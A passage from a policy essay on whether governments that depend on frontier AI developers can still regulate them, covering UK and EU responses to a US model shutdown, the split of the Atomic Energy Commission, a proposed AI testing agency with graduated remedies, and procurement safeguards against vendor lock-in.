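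The institute's need for access may have given ministers another reason to delay legislation. While developers share models voluntarily, ministers have less reason to require it, and some may fear that a bill would damage the relationship. But the institute lost access because of the September request even though Britain had passed no such law, so holding off on legislation had not protected that access.

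Britain also became more outspoken at about the time it regained access to the models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Ministers afraid of losing the models again would probably have kept quiet. Still, a call for international rules binds nobody, and it can be a way to postpone national rules. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted international principles to come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

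### Europe after the June shutdown

The June order showed European governments that they could lose an American model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, point out that customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts. They think this makes dependence on foreign models a serious security risk, but mostly a future one, because most successful hacks still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software.

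In an article for the Politeia Research Foundation, Emanuele Rossi asks how far America's allies can count on technology that Washington may restrict whenever it sees a threat to its own security. The article, summarised in Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, describes how OpenAI's Sam Altman met national leaders at the G7 summit in France under a protocol normally reserved for states.

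Building a European rival would be slow and expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that frontier systems use. European governments are therefore likely to rely on American models for years.

On 27 July, six weeks after the shutdown, an amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices.

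The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot have caused it. The Commission proposed it partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. It also wanted to cut red tape for European businesses, which it feared were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

Concern about competitiveness explains the EU's decision to postpone some duties better than dependence does. The postponed duties fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European. If the EU had been trying to please the American developers it relies on, it would have had more reason to postpone the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models like Claude and ChatGPT, which have applied since August 2025.

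The same point counts against trade pressure as the main cause. If the Commission had mainly been responding to that pressure, the general-purpose duties would have been the obvious concession. Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies, and the Commission surely had this in mind when it proposed the delay three months later. The threat may have strengthened the case for a delay, but the Commission already had its own reasons to want one.

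The EU can regulate companies it relies on because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It could start using these powers in August 2026. They give the EU a stronger legal right to examine Claude than the American or British testers have, although the EU has no frontier developer of its own. It may not have enough experts to use that right.

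Developers can still keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The next year it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Leaving such a large market would have cost those three a lot of sales, and each might have lost European customers to the others.

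That leverage works only while the company can decide whether to sell to Europe. Under another order like the one in June, the Commerce Department could forbid Anthropic to sell there even if Anthropic wanted to and complied with every European rule.

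## Which safeguards would keep a dependent government able to regulate?

A government that relies on AI firms might still regulate them well by separating the agencies that buy models from those that regulate them, giving the regulator its own legal power to test models, and writing purchasing rules that make it easier to switch suppliers. Congress tried a similar separation for nuclear power in 1974, but it only partly worked.

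### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

For two decades the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian nuclear power, developed new reactors, regulated the industry's safety and made the country's nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s its safety experts worried most about a meltdown, in which a reactor loses its cooling water and the fuel melts. Reactors had grown so large that the containment building might not contain a meltdown, so public safety depended on emergency cooling systems. There was hardly any experimental evidence that these would work.

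The AEC planned a test reactor to find out whether emergency cooling worked. But it diverted money from that project to the fast breeder reactor, a new design the AEC's chairman called "a priority national goal", according to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model reactor, without reaching the core.

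The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC still tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing it to license plants faster.

The Atomic Energy Commission was more a promoter of reactors than a customer for them. Still, its officials were in much the same position as those Braun studied at the European Central Bank, because they had to judge a safety question whose answer could set back their own work. Separating regulation from promotion is meant to prevent this conflict, because a regulator with no breeder programme to defend loses nothing when a test goes badly.

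In 1974 Congress gave nuclear development to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The law provided for five commissioners from both parties, an office of regulatory research and a large research budget (NRC 2014). The official history concludes that development priorities became less likely to override safety decisions, though that is the NRC's view of itself. Safety was not the only motive, since Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo partly to speed up licensing.

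Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Its inspectors relied heavily on the industry's own records, and it rarely used its limited power to impose fines. It was also reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. An AI regulator would likewise find it hardest to apply new standards to systems already in use. When a problem affected many plants, NRC officials could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. The damaged reactor had run for over a year with safety questions unresolved.

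The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work and some of its attitudes. A new AI regulator would probably also inherit attitudes from AI developers or the agencies that use their models, since many of its experts would come from them.

The NRC has also lost much of its independence from the White House. ProPublica reports that President Trump fired Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after Hanson spoke publicly about the agency's independence, the first time a president had fired an NRC commissioner. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews all the NRC's draft rules and that the Energy Department has taken over some of its authority. An administration official also told the NRC to expect to "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy or Defense Departments (E&E News, *Dem NRC members warn they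 could be fired over safety decisions*). If the NRC did so, a department that wanted a reactor could in effect approve it itself.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, denies that faster licensing has compromised safety and says that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). Faster decisions are not necessarily worse, and many critics thought the old NRC was too slow. But the 1974 arrangement was supposed to make this dispute unnecessary by giving the departments that wanted reactors no say in whether they were safe.

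The Supreme Court made such arrangements harder to protect on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that the decision affects dozens of agencies with similar protections, though the court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception. The law professor Cass Sunstein wants an AI Regulatory Commission but doubts that Congress can still make one independent. A president could publicly promise not to fire its members without cause, as Sunstein suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), but nobody could enforce that promise.

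Separating the regulation of AI models from their use can still remove some conflicts of interest, such as the NSA's role in choosing which models the voluntary testing framework covers. Congress could give that decision to a body that does not use frontier models in operations and let the NSA advise it. The president could overrule that body, but would have to do so openly if the law required the body to publish its findings.

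### A testing agency with graduated remedies

Separation does little unless the regulator can also inspect the companies and act on what it finds. Rasser proposes a new agency, built on the government's existing testing centre, that would review the security of every frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat from a model already in use, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days, and the developer could go to court.

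Three days is far too short to test a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser says the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. The remedy would depend on what it found.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access, more logging |
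| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review |

A mandatory review would make the regulator less reliant on developers' goodwill. The milder remedies would make forbearance less likely, because a regulator that can only switch a model off may do nothing if the military is using it. Ordering closer monitoring while the developer works on a fix would be easier. Something similar happened in banking, where prosecutors became more willing to convict large banks once they could do so without closing them. The June shutdown also supports using milder remedies. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which is the sort of patch Rasser would require for a narrow jailbreak, and Commerce might have obtained it without 18 days of disruption.

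Milder remedies also let a timid regulator avoid imposing stricter ones. It could classify every flaw in a popular model as narrow and ask for a patch, much as the NRC set problems aside by calling them generic. A law could prevent some of this by setting a minimum remedy for each kind of failure.

Deadlines create another weakness. Under Rasser's plan, an order lapses if the government misses its deadlines. This protects developers from indefinite restrictions, but it also means that anyone who can keep the agency short of staff can make a lapse more likely. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) identifies a similar problem in a framework that would make testing mandatory but let developers release a model if the testers ran out of time. Under that framework, the testers could not block a release even if they finished. Rasser puts the testing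 centre's staff at roughly 30 and cites proposals to fund it at $100 million a year. The government could easily afford that, but a president or Congress that wanted weak testing could refuse to fund it.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want an agency with wider responsibilities, which would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that the government has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technology, as when it used export controls against Anthropic. They also think rules for a few frontier developers would leave out the cloud services, app stores and search engines through which people reach AI.

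An agency with a wider remit, including power over cloud competition, could make it easier for a dependent government to change both its model and the company that hosts it, while Rasser's agency would deal only with the model's security. But the broader agency would also regulate many more industries, and each would have reason to lobby against the bill creating the agency or to try to weaken the agency afterwards.

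### Would the agency serve the industry?

Rasser expects critics to say that companies would capture any such agency, and replies that an agency could only improve on the closed process behind the June shutdown. His reply is persuasive about secrecy, but it does not show that every agency would be better than none. A permanent agency gives companies a fixed target for lobbying. Its approval could also reassure the public about an unsafe model, or give Congress an excuse to override stricter state laws.

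In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. By July the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would have no federal safety law to enforce and no agency overseeing it.

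Rasser would guard against capture with fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, several competing outside evaluators, published findings, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. The *Slaughter* ruling, issued more than three weeks before Rasser's article, probably makes the fixed terms unenforceable, but the other protections do not depend on them. Rasser would also have the agency borrow staff from the NSA. This would supply scarce expertise, but it would let the NSA, one of the government's most eager users of frontier models, influence how the agency judges them.

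### Buying so that agencies can leave

Purchasing rules are the main defence against hold-up, and the federal government already has some for AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It tells agencies to pay attention to moving their data and connecting different systems, to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that the memo also recommends fitting licences and intellectual property rights to the intended use, to avoid lock-in.

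The OECD's database of AI policies listed the budget office's memo M-25-22 as active in mid-2026. A December 2025 memo on political bias in AI applies alongside the office's earlier memos, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The December memo exempts the Defense Department's national security systems, where reliance on particular models is greatest. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the December memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for barely scrutinising existing contracts.

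M-25-22 has not prevented dependence, as the health department's plan for a no-bid Claude contract 18 months later shows. The department may have followed the memo and still become dependent, since staff habits can create lock-in even when the data are easy to move. The budget office can also withdraw its memos, and it has already dropped its requirement that agencies vet the security of the software they buy (GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting*).

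A stronger rule would require at least two qualified suppliers for any critical function. To qualify, each supplier's model would need to have clearance for the network, connect to the agency's software and do some of the real work. A signed contract alone would not be enough, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. The two models should also run on different companies' clouds. The agency would have to pay for two sets of connections and training and might lose a bulk discount, so the rule would make little sense for tasks like drafting memos.

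Agencies could also rehearse leaving an AI supplier. Once a year, a unit might work without its main model for a week and record what stopped, what slowed down and what the backup got wrong. With a rehearsal, the health department would have learned what depended on Claude before cutting off access. Rehearsals would also give regulators a real estimate of the harm from withdrawing a model. Nobody had a comparable estimate for HSBC in 2012. The EU already requires financial firms to test their exit plans for critical technology services. But managers may leave their most important systems out of a drill, and a government can ignore a plan in an emergency, as Switzerland did with Credit Suisse.

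Continuity terms would require a supplier to keep an installed model running for a set period after a contract ends and to help the agency move to a replacement. This would limit the threat of sudden withdrawal. Anthropic offered such help voluntarily, but another company might not. The terms would need a safety exception, because an agency could otherwise cite its contract to keep running a model that a regulator had found dangerous. They also would not help against an order like the one in June, which came from the government itself.

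### When both suppliers oppose the same rule

A second supplier helps when one company refuses a contract term, because its rival can gain business by accepting. But neither supplier gains business from the other by accepting a testing rule that delays every developer's models. If both held back their new models in response, the government would be little better off than with one supplier.

Each company could separately tell the Pentagon that the rule would delay its next model, without agreeing on a boycott, which might be illegal. Officials might then oppose the rule without being threatened. The praise for Hassabis's proposal suggests that competitors can easily come to prefer the same kind of regulation, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea. Agreement on a mild regulator also does not show that they would withhold models to avoid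 a strict one. A government can limit the damage by securing the right to keep using existing models, so that during a delay it lacks only the next version's improvements.

A model of its own would protect the government better. Goodwin and Salem want civil servants to design and build the AI tools the state needs, especially for national security. Matching the frontier would be extremely expensive. If costs keep growing by two to three and a half times a year, as estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, a public programme that kept pace would cost between eight and 43 times as much after three years. Running a downloadable model on government computers is much more realistic. It would need hardware, security approval and skilled staff, and would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, but it could keep essential work going during a dispute. A well-equipped testing centre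 would be cheaper still, at around $84 million a year by one estimate that Rasser cites. Even modest plans to build conflict with current policy, however, because the budget office is pressing agencies to buy commercial products instead of custom ones (GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings*).

### Willingness is the hardest to protect

The safeguards protect different things, and the ranking below is a judgment based on the cases above.

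| What a government could lose | Best protection | Next best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Two working suppliers and rehearsed exits | A model the government can run itself | Every supplier may oppose the same rule |
| Independent judgment | Legal power to test models | Public experts with their own budget | Politicians can cut the money or suppress the findings |
| Willingness to regulate | A regulator separate from the buyers | Graduated remedies | The president can dismiss the regulator, and Congress may never create one |

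The claim that good institutions make dependence harmless is most convincing for the government's bargaining power. Agencies could adopt most of the purchasing rules without a new law, and it is in their interest to do so because the rules lower their bills and their risk. Protecting the government's independent judgment requires legislation and small but steady funding.

These safeguards do the least to protect a government's willingness to regulate. Having two suppliers and a testing laboratory makes it easier for officials to act, but they can still choose not to. A law could remove part of that choice. Bank supervisors, for example, must restrict a bank that is short of capital. A similar law for AI would ban the sale of a model that failed a specified test until it passed. The law would need a test as hard to dispute as a capital ratio, and none exists yet. Even then, a dependent government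 could make the test easier to pass.

Congress would also have to be willing to regulate in order to pass the law, and that willingness is what the law is supposed to protect. Governments became willing to regulate banks after the 2008 crisis, but a country would rather not wait for a comparable AI crisis. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for moving some power over AI beyond the executive branch's control, and the states already have some. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will require independent audits, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. A president cannot fire a state's regulators, and states rely less on frontier models than the Pentagon does. But the administration wants to override many state AI laws and to make some federal infrastructure money depend on a state's AI policy. If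 it succeeds, the federal government, which relies on the models most, will hold most of the power to regulate them.
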